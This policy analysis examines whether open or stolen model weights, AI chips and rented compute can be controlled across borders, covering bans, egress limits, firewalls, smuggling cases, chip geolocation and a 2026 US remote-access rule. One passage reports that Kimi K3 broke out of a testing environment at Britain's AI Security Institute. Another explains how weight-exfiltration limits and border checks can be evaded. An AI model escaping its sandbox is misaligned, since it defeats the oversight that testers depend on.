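*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) recounts that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and released its weights on July 27. During those eleven days, the Chinese government could have ordered Moonshot to withhold the weights. After the release, an order could only have stopped Moonshot and Chinese websites from offering them. Announcement 48 came 81 days after the release. K3 exceeds the draft's limit of two trillion parameters, but its weights would be exempt because they are already public.

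Sharma cites independent measures that place K3 within one generation of the leading American models. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* adds that K3 was the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Leaderboards measure only some abilities, and developers can tune models to score well on them.

Government tests give a better idea of the risk, and some of the results were worrying. K3 succeeded in one of ten simulated network attacks. According to Ding and Anderson, it also broke out of a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. It did not try to break into other companies' websites. Researchers said the test showed that K3 lacked cybersecurity controls.

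The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also estimated how far other Chinese open models trail the best American ones. National Law Review reports that the center put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May 2026. In July the center judged Z.AI's GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. If that gap holds, keeping an American model closed may delay the open release of similar abilities by about half a year. The delay could be longer for a particular dangerous skill, or shorter if Chinese developers distil the American model.

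### Keeping a foreign model out

A government can ban a foreign model from its own systems. Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices in January 2025, and Australia banned it from federal government systems the next month. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two wider American bans that were pending in October 2026. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill, would bar federal agencies from using AI models from "foreign entities of concern" or software that relies on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would direct the Pentagon to ban models from ten named Chinese companies, along with models that others substantially derived from those companies' models by fine-tuning, compression or distillation.

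Procurement bans are fairly easy to enforce because the government can inspect its own machines and require suppliers to disclose what they use. They are harder to enforce against derived models. In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, launched a model without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed this after a user noticed the name in an identifier the company had left visible. Experts with access to the weights can usually recognise a fine-tuned copy, but a distilled model has different weights, so a supplier could hide its origin much more easily.

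App bans apply to the developer's own service. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in February and let them resume in April. Regulators can easily check whether an app is in a store. But these measures covered personal data sent to DeepSeek, and an Italian company could still download the open weights and run them on its own server.

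The European Union instead puts duties on developers that offer models there, wherever they are based. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, a threshold one-tenth of the American and Chinese ones. Developers of such models must test them and reduce serious risks even if the weights are open. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that hosts its model can comply by cutting off European users. If the weights are open, the developer can delete its own upload and tell users to stop using the model, but it cannot remove their copies.

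The strictest measure would forbid people to possess the weights. Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in 2025, comes close. Just Security reports that it would ban imports of all AI models from China, including open ones. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, also introduced in 2025, included an offence of possessing image generators made for producing child sexual abuse material. A ban on possessing Kimi K3 would be much harder to justify, because it is a general-purpose model with many lawful uses rather than a tool made for a crime.

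A ban on possession is also the hardest measure to enforce. Hugging Face may have records of who downloaded a file, but not of copies that people passed on privately. To find those copies, the police would have to search people's machines, and they would first need a reason to suspect the owners. The table compares the measures.

| Measure | Example | Legal position in late 2026 | What authorities can detect |
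|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement ban | Pentagon ban on DeepSeek | In force | Software on government machines, suppliers' declarations |
| Ban on derived models | Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | Pending in October | Fine-tuned copies if they can examine the weights, distilled ones rarely |
| App ban | Italian order against DeepSeek | Imposed in January 2025 | Apps in official stores |
| Duties on developers | EU AI Act | In force | Known developers and public uploads |
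| Import ban | Hawley's bill | Bill only | Some downloads from public websites |

Putting a Chinese developer on the Entity List, as some people expected after the distillation accusations, would not by itself keep its models out of the United States. The list restricts exports to a company, not downloads from it. BIS added Zhipu in January 2025, and Americans could still download the GLM models the company published afterwards.

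### Where controls might still work

A general ban would also be expensive. National Law Review reports that Chinese models accounted for about 61 percent of the tokens processed in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for about 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face. OpenRouter's customers are mostly price-conscious developers, so its figure overstates the Chinese share of the whole market, but many American companies would still have to replace models they use.

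Supporters of open release see its permanence as an advantage. A company that runs its own copy of a model can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt or a government cuts off the hosted service, as happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June. Security teams can inspect an open model and adapt it to their own systems. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) also defends open models as competition, arguing that free models do little harm to closed developers if customers keep paying for the best closed models, and that if customers switch, the closed models were not worth the extra price.

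The competition argument addresses the effect on developers' income but not misuse. Ding and Anderson cite the security company CrowdStrike, which found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Just Security proposes assessing each model before release and restricting only the most dangerous ones to approved researchers. This would keep most of the benefits of open release, as long as the tests find the dangerous abilities in time.

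A pre-release test in the United States, however, would not stop a developer in Beijing. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the American government should ban open models that fail a safety review, and that the ban would work in practice because Hugging Face and the large cloud companies are American. He cites the reporter Tony Peng, who takes the opposing view that a ban would affect only law-abiding companies and criminals abroad would download the file anyway. MacCarthy concedes that American law cannot easily reach foreign data centres and recommends cooperation with China.

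Peng is right about anyone who already has a copy and the means to run it. But as MacCarthy points out, many other people depend on a few large companies, and a ban would discourage businesses from building products on a forbidden model. Khawam (2026) takes a position between them in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, arguing that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints, the places where a government can act on many users at once.

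For a model as large as Kimi K3, the most plausible chokepoints after release are the websites that distribute the file and the companies that sell or rent out enough accelerators to run it. A government could require cloud companies to refuse to run a listed model, but they would have to look more closely at what their customers run. For a model that fits on a laptop, only the websites are a chokepoint, and each user has to download the file only once.

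## Can data be stopped at a border?

A country that cannot recall a model's weights from abroad might try to stop the file from leaving. Customs officers can inspect cargo because it has to pass through ports, airports and road crossings. Data also crosses borders at particular places, but there is an enormous amount of it and most is encrypted, so a network operator can carry a stolen model abroad without knowing it.

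### Where data crosses

Most data that crosses an ocean travels through fibre-optic cables on the seabed. Each cable comes ashore at a landing station, where it joins the networks on land. TeleGeography's *2026 Submarine Cable Map* (2026) shows 1,893 landing stations worldwide. Satellites account for just 0.37 percent of US international capacity, according to American government statistics cited in TeleGeography's *Submarine Cable Frequently Asked Questions*.

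The sender's computer splits a file into small packets, and network operators forward each one according to its destination address. Operators hand traffic to each other at exchange points, which are buildings where many networks connect. Packets travelling between two Canadian cities sometimes pass through the United States, so a border crossing alone does not show that anyone is exporting data.

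A government could order operators to inspect traffic at landing stations and exchange points. This is easiest where a few companies control the crossings, as in China, where state-owned carriers run the international gateways. China's telecoms plan for 2026 to 2030 includes expanding international bandwidth and improving the layout of those gateways.

In the United States, private companies own many of the cables, and much of the traffic bypasses the public internet. Content and cloud companies such as Google and Amazon account for at least 80 percent of the bandwidth used across the Atlantic, across the Pacific and within Asia, according to TeleGeography's *The State of the Network* (2026). Many cloud companies and some data-centre operators run private networks outside the public internet (Brodsky, *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps*, 2026). Inspectors at a public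 exchange would therefore miss weights sent between two data centres on one company's own network.

### What an inspector can see

Encryption scrambles the contents of a packet but leaves its address readable, because operators need the address to deliver it. An inspector can record which two addresses are exchanging data, how much and when. An encrypted web connection also usually reveals the website's name as it opens, though a newer standard hides this. If the sender uses a virtual private network (VPN), which relays traffic through another server, the inspector sees the relay's address instead of the final destination's.

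A border inspector cannot tell what encrypted data contains. Encrypted weights look like random bytes, and so do encrypted films, medical scans and company backups. A digital fingerprint of the stolen file will not match the encrypted copy, because encryption changes the bytes.

Some governments have tried to read encrypted traffic. In 2019 Kazakhstan told internet users to install a government certificate that would have let the authorities decrypt their web connections. Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked the certificate in their browsers. Even if the plan had succeeded, it would not have let the authorities read files that were encrypted before being sent.

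### One file in a day's traffic

DE-CIX runs Europe's largest internet exchange, in Frankfurt. *Global data traffic volume hits record-breaking 79 exabytes at Internet Exchanges* (DE-CIX, 2026) reports that the Frankfurt exchange carried 48 exabytes in 2025, an average of about 131,500 terabytes a day. A 1.4-terabyte file, about the size of Kimi K3's weights, would be about 0.001 percent of an average day's traffic.

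On July 7, 2026, traffic through the DE-CIX internet exchange in Frankfurt reached a record 19.6 terabits a second (DE-CIX, 2026). At that rate, 1.4 terabytes passes through in about 0.6 seconds. Some of this traffic never leaves Germany, so the exchange only approximates a border crossing. A single large sea cable can have more capacity. TeleGeography lists a capacity of 224 terabits a second for MAREA, which connects the United States and Spain, though cable owners rarely install all the equipment needed to reach the maximum.

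Suppose the authorities set an alarm for every transfer of more than a terabyte. If transfers the size of K3's weights made up 1 percent of Frankfurt's traffic, the alarm would go off about 940 times a day. Company backups, film studios' footage, observatories' data and cloud companies' copies between data centres would all set it off, and investigators could not open the files to tell them from stolen weights. A thief could avoid the alarm by sending the weights slowly or in parts, and lowering the threshold would flag many more innocent senders.

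### Limiting what leaves the building

A limit on outgoing data works much better at the building that holds the weights than at a border. Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025 as part of the security measures accompanying its Claude Opus 4 model. Crouse (2025) explains in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that the limits are meant to prevent theft of the complete weights. The website AI for Less Suffering quotes Anthropic as expecting to set them low enough that a thief who had broken into much of its network would still find it very difficult to get the weights out before being noticed.

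Limits on outgoing traffic work because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. Suppose a group of servers produces 10 billion tokens of answers a day, or about 45 gigabytes of text. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at 90 gigabytes a day, a thief who uses all the spare capacity needs 31 days to copy 1.4 terabytes. The servers' outgoing traffic would be double its normal level for that month, while the same transfer would be too small to notice in Frankfurt's daily total.

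The developer also knows which machines hold the weights and where they normally send data. A government inspecting a cable doesn't know this about the millions of senders whose traffic passes through it. The developer can stop a suspicious transfer without cutting off anyone else, and it can require two people to approve a large one.

These limits have weaknesses. A developer whose servers produce a trillion tokens a day sends out about 4.5 terabytes of text, more than three times the size of the weights file, so a single cap on all its traffic would hardly slow a thief, and the developer needs separate caps for small groups of servers. Developers also copy weights between data centres on purpose, and a thief could abuse the exception that allows this. An insider could carry the weights out on a drive without using the network. Still, a government that wants to keep closed weights within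 its borders would probably gain more by requiring such limits at the few laboratories that need them than by inspecting its international cables.

### How well national filters work

China's national filter, often called the Great Firewall, is the best-known attempt to control data at a border. It gives false answers when a computer looks up the address of a forbidden website, interrupts connections that contain a forbidden name, and blocks all traffic to some addresses.

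China's national firewall blocks known websites reliably. *Automatic Generation of Web Censorship Probe Lists* (2024) examines websites that had already shown signs of blocking in Beijing and Shanghai. The researchers tested each site directly against the firewall at least three times and confirmed that its address-lookup filter blocked 429 of 457 sites from the Beijing list (94 percent) and 422 of 461 from the Shanghai list (92 percent). Because the researchers tested only sites they already suspected were blocked, the figures do not show how much forbidden material gets through overall.

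India's filtering has much larger gaps. The government and courts order internet providers to block websites, and each provider chooses its own blocking method. In 2020 Kushagra Singh, Gurshabad Grover and Varun Bansal tested six providers that together served more than 98 percent of India's internet users. They found 4,033 websites that at least one provider blocked, but all six blocked only 1,115 of them, or 28 percent. People could often reach a forbidden site by switching providers.

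Blocking a website is also easier than stopping a file, which can be copied to another address. Hugging Face has been unavailable in China without a VPN since 2023, but Chinese developers can get many of the same models from ModelScope or from sites that mirror Hugging Face. People in China can also buy connections around the firewall from commercial services known as "airports", the subject of *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (2026).

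The firewall's operators have tried to detect such connections without reading them. Mingshi Wu and colleagues reported in 2023 that the firewall had begun blocking connections that looked completely random from the first byte, as those of many circumvention tools do. It let through anything that resembled a common type of traffic, including ordinary encrypted web connections, so it would not stop a thief from uploading weights over one. The researchers estimated that the method, applied broadly, could block about 0.6 percent of normal traffic by mistake. The operators seem to have limited these mistakes by checking only connections to certain foreign hosting companies, and only about a quarter of those.

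### What filtering costs an open economy

Mistaken blocking matters more in a country whose businesses depend on foreign services. In a 2016 survey by the American Chamber of Commerce in China, about four in five companies said internet censorship hurt their business. The survey measured opinions rather than lost income, and it covered companies that had already adapted to the firewall.

Blocking internet addresses can disrupt services other than the target. When Russia tried to block the messaging app Telegram in April 2018, the app moved to addresses belonging to Amazon and Google, and the Russian regulator blocked more than 15 million addresses trying to stop it. This disrupted online shops and other services, but Telegram kept working. Russia lifted the ban in June 2020, though it has since installed more capable filters in internet providers' networks.

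Democracies can cause similar damage even when they block for a narrower purpose. Since February 2025, Spanish internet providers have blocked some IP addresses during football matches, under a court order against illegal streaming. Some of these addresses belong to Cloudflare, an American company that uses each address for many customers' websites, so unrelated businesses have gone offline too. Providers trying to block model weights would have even less information to work with, because the Spanish providers at least know which addresses are streaming the matches.

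### Sixty drives to Malaysia

People can avoid network controls by carrying data by hand, as the printed PGP books showed in the 1990s. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes four Chinese engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with a suitcase containing 15 hard drives. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training an AI model. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre.

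The engineers flew because they thought sending the data over the internet could take months. They must have expected a connection much slower than 1 gigabit a second, at which 80 terabytes would take about a week. At 100 megabits a second, it would take 74 days. Before leaving China, they had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because large changes would be difficult after they left.

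They divided the drives among four suitcases so that Malaysian customs officers would be less suspicious than if they had carried them in one piece of luggage, as they had the year before. The company had first rented the servers through a Singaporean subsidiary. When Nvidia and its vendors began checking more strictly who was using the chips, the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead, so the company registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors.

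The engineers later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of data, including the new model's weights. That much data would fit on a single drive. Even at 100 megabits a second, sending 500 gigabytes over the internet would take only about 11 hours, so stopping the engineers at the airport would not have kept the weights in Malaysia for long.

Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) reported in June that the Malaysian government was looking into the case. It is not obvious what a customs officer could have objected to, because the drives contained training data that apparently belonged to the company, and the chips stayed in Malaysia. Huang and Lin note that the layers of intermediaries between the American chipmakers and the Chinese users made it hard to tell whether anyone was breaking American rules.

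### Searching devices at the airport

American border officers have broad powers to search electronic devices, including hard drives and memory sticks. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's directive *Border Search of Electronic Devices* (2026), in effect since January 2026, applies to people leaving the country as well as those entering. It mentions export-controlled information and stolen company secrets among the things a search can reveal.

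An officer may look through a device without any suspicion. Connecting equipment to copy or analyse its contents requires a supervisor's approval and either reasonable suspicion of a violation or a national security concern. If a password or encryption prevents the inspection, the officer may keep the device, normally for up to five days, though senior officials can extend this. Officers may not use the device to open files stored only on a remote server.

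Courts disagree about how far these powers go. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP increases searches of electronic devices at the border*, seven federal appeals courts allow phone searches without a warrant, while two require one in at least some circumstances. One of those two, the Ninth Circuit, covers California, where several leading AI laboratories are based. In 2019 it held that officers may search a phone without a warrant only for digital contraband (files that are themselves illegal to carry), not for other evidence of a crime. The customs agency counts export-controlled information as contraband, but weights are no longer on the export control list, so it is less clear that a stolen model would count.

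Officers search very few travellers' devices. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project gives 55,318 device searches in the 2025 fiscal year, and Steptoe's *Navigating US Border Searches of Electronic Devices* gives more than 419 million travellers, or about one search for every 7,600 people. Most searches are also brief. CP24's *Electronic device searches by US border officials are on the rise* (2025) reports that officers used the more thorough method on only 1,075 of the 14,899 devices they searched between April and July 2025. A thief leaving the United States by air is even less likely to be searched, since departing passengers don't routinely go through customs.

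Even an officer who picks the right traveller may not recognise the file, because it can have any name and the drive may be encrypted. A thief working for a foreign government might avoid the search by sending the drive in a diplomatic bag, which international law forbids other states to open or hold.

Device searches are much more useful when officers know whom to stop. If a laboratory's staff notice that an engineer has copied the weights and is about to fly abroad, officers can wait at the airport and hold the engineer's drive, even if they cannot read it. This can work only if staff notice the copying before the plane leaves and the engineer has not already sent a copy abroad.

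## Can chips and rented computing power be controlled across borders?

A customs officer can recognise a server full of accelerators, but not a stolen model on an encrypted drive. Running a large model at a useful speed requires such machines. The United States has restricted sales of the best ones to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved many there. Chinese companies have also rented accelerators in other countries, which American rules did not clearly forbid until November 2026.

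### Why chips look easier to stop

Weights can be copied at almost no cost, but a smuggler who wants a thousand accelerators has to obtain and move every one of them, and few companies can supply them. Nvidia and AMD design most of the accelerators sold outside China, TSMC makes nearly all of those chips in Taiwan, and three companies make the fast memory that goes with them. The American government can pressure all of these companies, so it can limit the supply before any chip reaches a port.

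The machines are also conspicuous. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and costs several hundred thousand dollars. Few buyers can pay for hundreds of them, and each sale leaves invoices, shipping papers and warranty records.

Single chips are much easier to move. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a Chinese student had flown home from Singapore with six Nvidia accelerators in his luggage. Moving the 32 H200s in Nvidia's published set-up for Kimi K3 would take six such trips, and the buyer would still need servers for them.

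A Chinese company may be able to get H200s legally. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began considering licences for China case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. AMD's MI325X, at 20,919, is just under the limit. Such controls can still limit China's access to the newest chips and the total number it gets, but they cannot be expected to stop a Chinese company from getting a few dozen capable accelerators.

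### How many get through

Nobody has a count of smuggled chips, so estimates vary widely. In a 2025 report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied on reports of individual smuggling operations and assumptions about undetected ones.

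In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the previous three months, based on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade. If each accelerator cost between $30,000 and $60,000, including its share of the server, that would be about 17,000 to 33,000 accelerators in three months, or 67,000 to 133,000 a year at the same rate. The annual figure is the same order of magnitude as the CNAS median, but both estimates draw on the small part of the trade that outsiders have seen. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion.

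The uncertainty matters a great deal for judging how large a model Chinese companies could train, but much less for judging whether they could run stolen or published weights. Even 10,000 H200-class chips, the bottom of the CNAS range, could run about 300 copies of K3, at 32 chips per copy.

Criminal cases give firmer evidence about methods. The table lists four, with the sums and routes that prosecutors gave.

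| Where and when the case became public | Goods | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | Servers worth $390 million | Singapore to Malaysia, final destination unclear |
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100s delivered, later shipments of H100s and H200s stopped | Through Malaysia and Thailand to China |
| Texas, December 2025 | H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million | From the United States to China, with false shipping papers |
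| New York, March 2026 | Servers worth $2.5 billion sold, at least $510 million of them diverted | Through Taiwan and Southeast Asia to China |

In the Texas case, a company and its owner pleaded guilty. The figures in the New York case are still allegations. Prosecutors there charged three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, but not the company. They say the accused set up dummy servers in a warehouse to satisfy inspectors and used a hair dryer to move labels from the real machines to the dummies. At $400,000 for a server with eight accelerators, $510 million would buy about 10,000 accelerators, so this one case would match the low end of the CNAS estimate for all of 2024.

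The Singapore case shows how much the law of the transit country matters. Singapore does not directly enforce other countries' export controls, so its prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to the suppliers about who would use the servers. Without the alleged lies, the prosecutors might have had no crime to charge.

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia, was one of Nvidia's large customers in the region. *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies. The larger figure may include undelivered orders, but neither article explains the difference.

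American officials suspect that Megaspeed sent chips to China, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), but nobody has publicly proved it. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) relays a report that the US government has wanted to put the company on an entity list. Singapore's police said in 2025 that they were investigating whether Megaspeed had broken local law. The company denies diverting chips.

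It is reasonable to ask how carefully Nvidia checked Megaspeed as a customer, but even evidence of poor checks would not show where the chips went.

The suspicion could mean either that Megaspeed's chips were sent to China, which would have needed an American licence, or that they stayed in Malaysia while Chinese customers used them over the internet, which most lawyers thought was legal at the time. An inspector who counted the machines in Malaysia could detect missing chips but not remote use. The count would also have to be nearly complete, because even a small share of the chips could run many copies of a model. At $40,000 per accelerator, $4.8 billion buys about 120,000. If 5 percent of those were missing, the 6,000 missing chips could run more than 180 copies of K3.

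The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister responded in November 2026 by saying that data centres would have to disclose their accelerator imports and electricity use. Electricity use is a useful check because a warehouse of dummy servers uses almost no power.

### Checking where a chip is

American officials have reportedly hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips. A tracker in the packaging can show that a crate went to the wrong country, but not where the chips go after someone unpacks them.

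A location check built into the chip would last longer. Satellite positioning works poorly inside a data centre and is fairly easy to fake, so most proposals measure how long the chip takes to answer a message. A landmark, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret digital key and sends it back, which shows that this particular chip answered. The landmark measures the delay.

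Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within one millisecond of sending a query, the chip cannot be more than 100 kilometres of fibre away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A chip in a data centre in Johor, just across the strait, can pass that test. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Relaying the message through another computer can only add to the delay.

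A quick answer therefore proves that a chip is near, but a slow one may be due to network congestion or a long cable route rather than distance. A landmark also needs to be close enough to show which country the chip is in, which is difficult near a border such as the one between Thailand and Cambodia (the United States has an arms embargo on Cambodia but not on Thailand).

Nvidia developed software of this kind in 2025. Customers could choose to install it, and it was to work first on the company's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300. Older chips in smugglers' hands would go unchecked. A smuggler could also disconnect a newer chip from the internet, and the authorities would have to decide whether it had gone offline because of theft, a repair or a power failure. Someone who extracted the secret key could make a computer in Malaysia respond in place of a chip in China.

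One response is to make chips stop working unless they check in regularly. This would make smuggling much less profitable. But it would also let the American government turn off computers in other countries, and many lawful customers would refuse to buy chips on those terms. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained such a mechanism. Nvidia said they did not.

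The Chip Security Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require location checks for restricted chips. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the requirement and make sellers report chips they learn have been diverted. It does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

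Even a perfect location check would not detect computing power rented to users abroad. If a company in Shanghai rents an accelerator in Johor and uses it over the internet, the accelerator is still at its documented location and would pass the check.

### When renting was not an export

BIS long held that renting out computing power, like offering software on a remote server, was not an export. According to the advice WilmerHale quotes, this is because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. On this view, requiring an export licence to rent out a server makes as little sense as requiring one to let a foreign visitor use a university computer.

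In October 2023 BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly address whether this included chips that a Chinese company only rented. Data-centre operators generally assumed that it did not. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of the most advanced American AI chips, and much of the new capacity served Chinese tenants. The four engineers who carried hard drives from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 used this kind of rental arrangement.

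Both sides expected the arrangement to end. The Tech Portal cites a Reuters report of November 12, 2026 that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity in foreign data centres before a rule appeared. Nvidia had lobbied against such a rule.

### The rule of November 2026

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19 and formally rescinded the 2025 rule on weights. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies even though the public can comment on it until January 19, 2027. Unusually, BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the new rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

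The main provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre gives certain customers access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides on applications case by case.

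The total covers all such customers at one data centre, or across several that share work over a network. An operator therefore cannot get under the threshold by spreading one large Chinese customer over three connected buildings. Not connecting the buildings might get it under, and Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether to keep them separate.

BIS also counts computing power that a customer uses on someone else's behalf. If a Singaporean company rents accelerators to train a model for a company in Beijing, or to supply such a company with a model, the rental counts towards the total. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that suppliers must consider who controls a customer as well as who owns it. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the rule by spinning off foreign subsidiaries. BIS exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such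 as those of online shops, but a supplier that relies on this exemption has to tell BIS.

Suppliers must ask a data centre for the results of its checks on its customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it can resolve the doubt. When a sale needs no licence, the supplier must warn the buyer that a later change of use may need one.

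That later duty applies to the data centre itself. Suppose an operator in Johor bought a thousand H100s for Malaysian customers and in 2027 wants to let a Chinese company use all of them. The operator would need an American licence even though no chip has moved, because BIS treats the change as a transfer within Malaysia. Operators that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that miss the deadline risk losing future supplies.

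The rule separately requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS believes the risk of diversion there is higher than normal, and says it will consider measures against countries that tolerate evasion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends monthly reports. The exemption does not cover the rule on remote access, so an American cloud company in Johor can receive chips without a licence but may still need one to rent them to Chinese customers.

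Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates as a country for which a licence is required, with an exception for approved companies. Other law firms list only the five countries. Morrison Foerster says the rule restored some older licence requirements for other groups of countries, which probably explains the difference.

### What 12 million TPP buys

The rule's limit is an amount of computing power, so the number of chips it allows depends on the chip model. At 15,832 TPP per H100, the limit of 12 million TPP equals just under 758 H100s. The table repeats this calculation for two newer Nvidia chips, using the TPP figures in *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, and shows the share of the limit that 64 chips use.

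| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | TPP of 64 chips | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 1.0 million | 8 percent |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 2.3 million | 19 percent |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 3.5 million | 29 percent |

Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators for serving K3 efficiently. That many H100s would reach about a twelfth of the threshold, and that many B300s more than a quarter, but K3 needs fewer B300s. Nvidia's published set-up uses 16 GB300s, which contain the same chip as the B300 and total 864,000 TPP, or 7 percent of the threshold.

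Someone staying below the threshold could therefore run 23 copies of K3 on H200s, at 32 chips per copy, or 13 copies on GB300s, at 16 chips per copy. At the speeds in Nvidia's tests, the H200 copies would handle 92 requests at once. The GB300 copies would handle 312, and together could produce about 1.6 billion tokens a day. The same limit allows a much larger service on newer hardware because TPP measures a chip's peak calculating speed, while the speed of a running model also depends on memory and the links between chips.

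A service that can handle 312 requests at once is tiny compared with a public chatbot with millions of users, but it has far more capacity than a group of hackers or a government laboratory would need to use a stolen model.

The limit of 757 H100s is, however, a serious obstacle to a Chinese company that wants to use rented data centres to train a model with 10^26 operations. Both the American rule of 2025 and the Chinese draft catalogue would have controlled a model at that scale. If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 757 of them need about ten and a half years to train it. A developer that wants to finish in three months needs about 32,000, more than 40 times the limit.

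The threshold is less of an obstacle to smaller training runs. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, published in December 2024, took about 2.79 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links. That would take about 153 days on 757 accelerators. The figure excludes experiments and failed attempts, but a company willing to wait could train a similar model without exceeding the threshold. Fine-tuning a stolen model to remove its refusals would need only a small fraction of that computing power.

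The rule would have covered the four engineers' employer, which rented about 300 servers. If each server held eight H100-class accelerators, the total was about 38 million TPP, three times the threshold. Using a Malaysian company with three Malaysian directors would not have avoided the rule, provided the data centre found out who was behind the company.

### The other test

A rental below 12 million TPP can still be restricted. BIS now says that its October 2023 rule already covered any data centre where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the total computing power. This older test has no minimum size, so a Chinese company's rental of 64 H100s would be covered in a data centre with 100 of them, but not in a very large one.

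The two tests together produce some odd results. The table applies them to hypothetical rentals and assumes that none of the data centre's other customers count towards the total.

| Customer | What it rents | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai company | 64 of 10,000 H100s in Malaysia | No |
| Shanghai company | 64 of 100 H100s in Malaysia | Probably, if BIS is right about the 2023 rule |
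| Shanghai company | 1,000 of 10,000 H100s in Malaysia | Yes |
| Turkish company working for itself | 1,000 of 10,000 H100s in Malaysia | No |
| Shanghai company | 1,000 of 10,000 H100s in Virginia | Apparently not |

The last row follows from the scope of export law. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* points out that chips installed in the United States have never been exported, so the text of the new rule does not cover them. A Chinese company could apparently rent chips in Virginia that it would need a licence to rent in Malaysia. For stolen weights, this gap is smaller than it seems, because American police can search a data centre in Virginia. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, which would have made such searches easier, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule.

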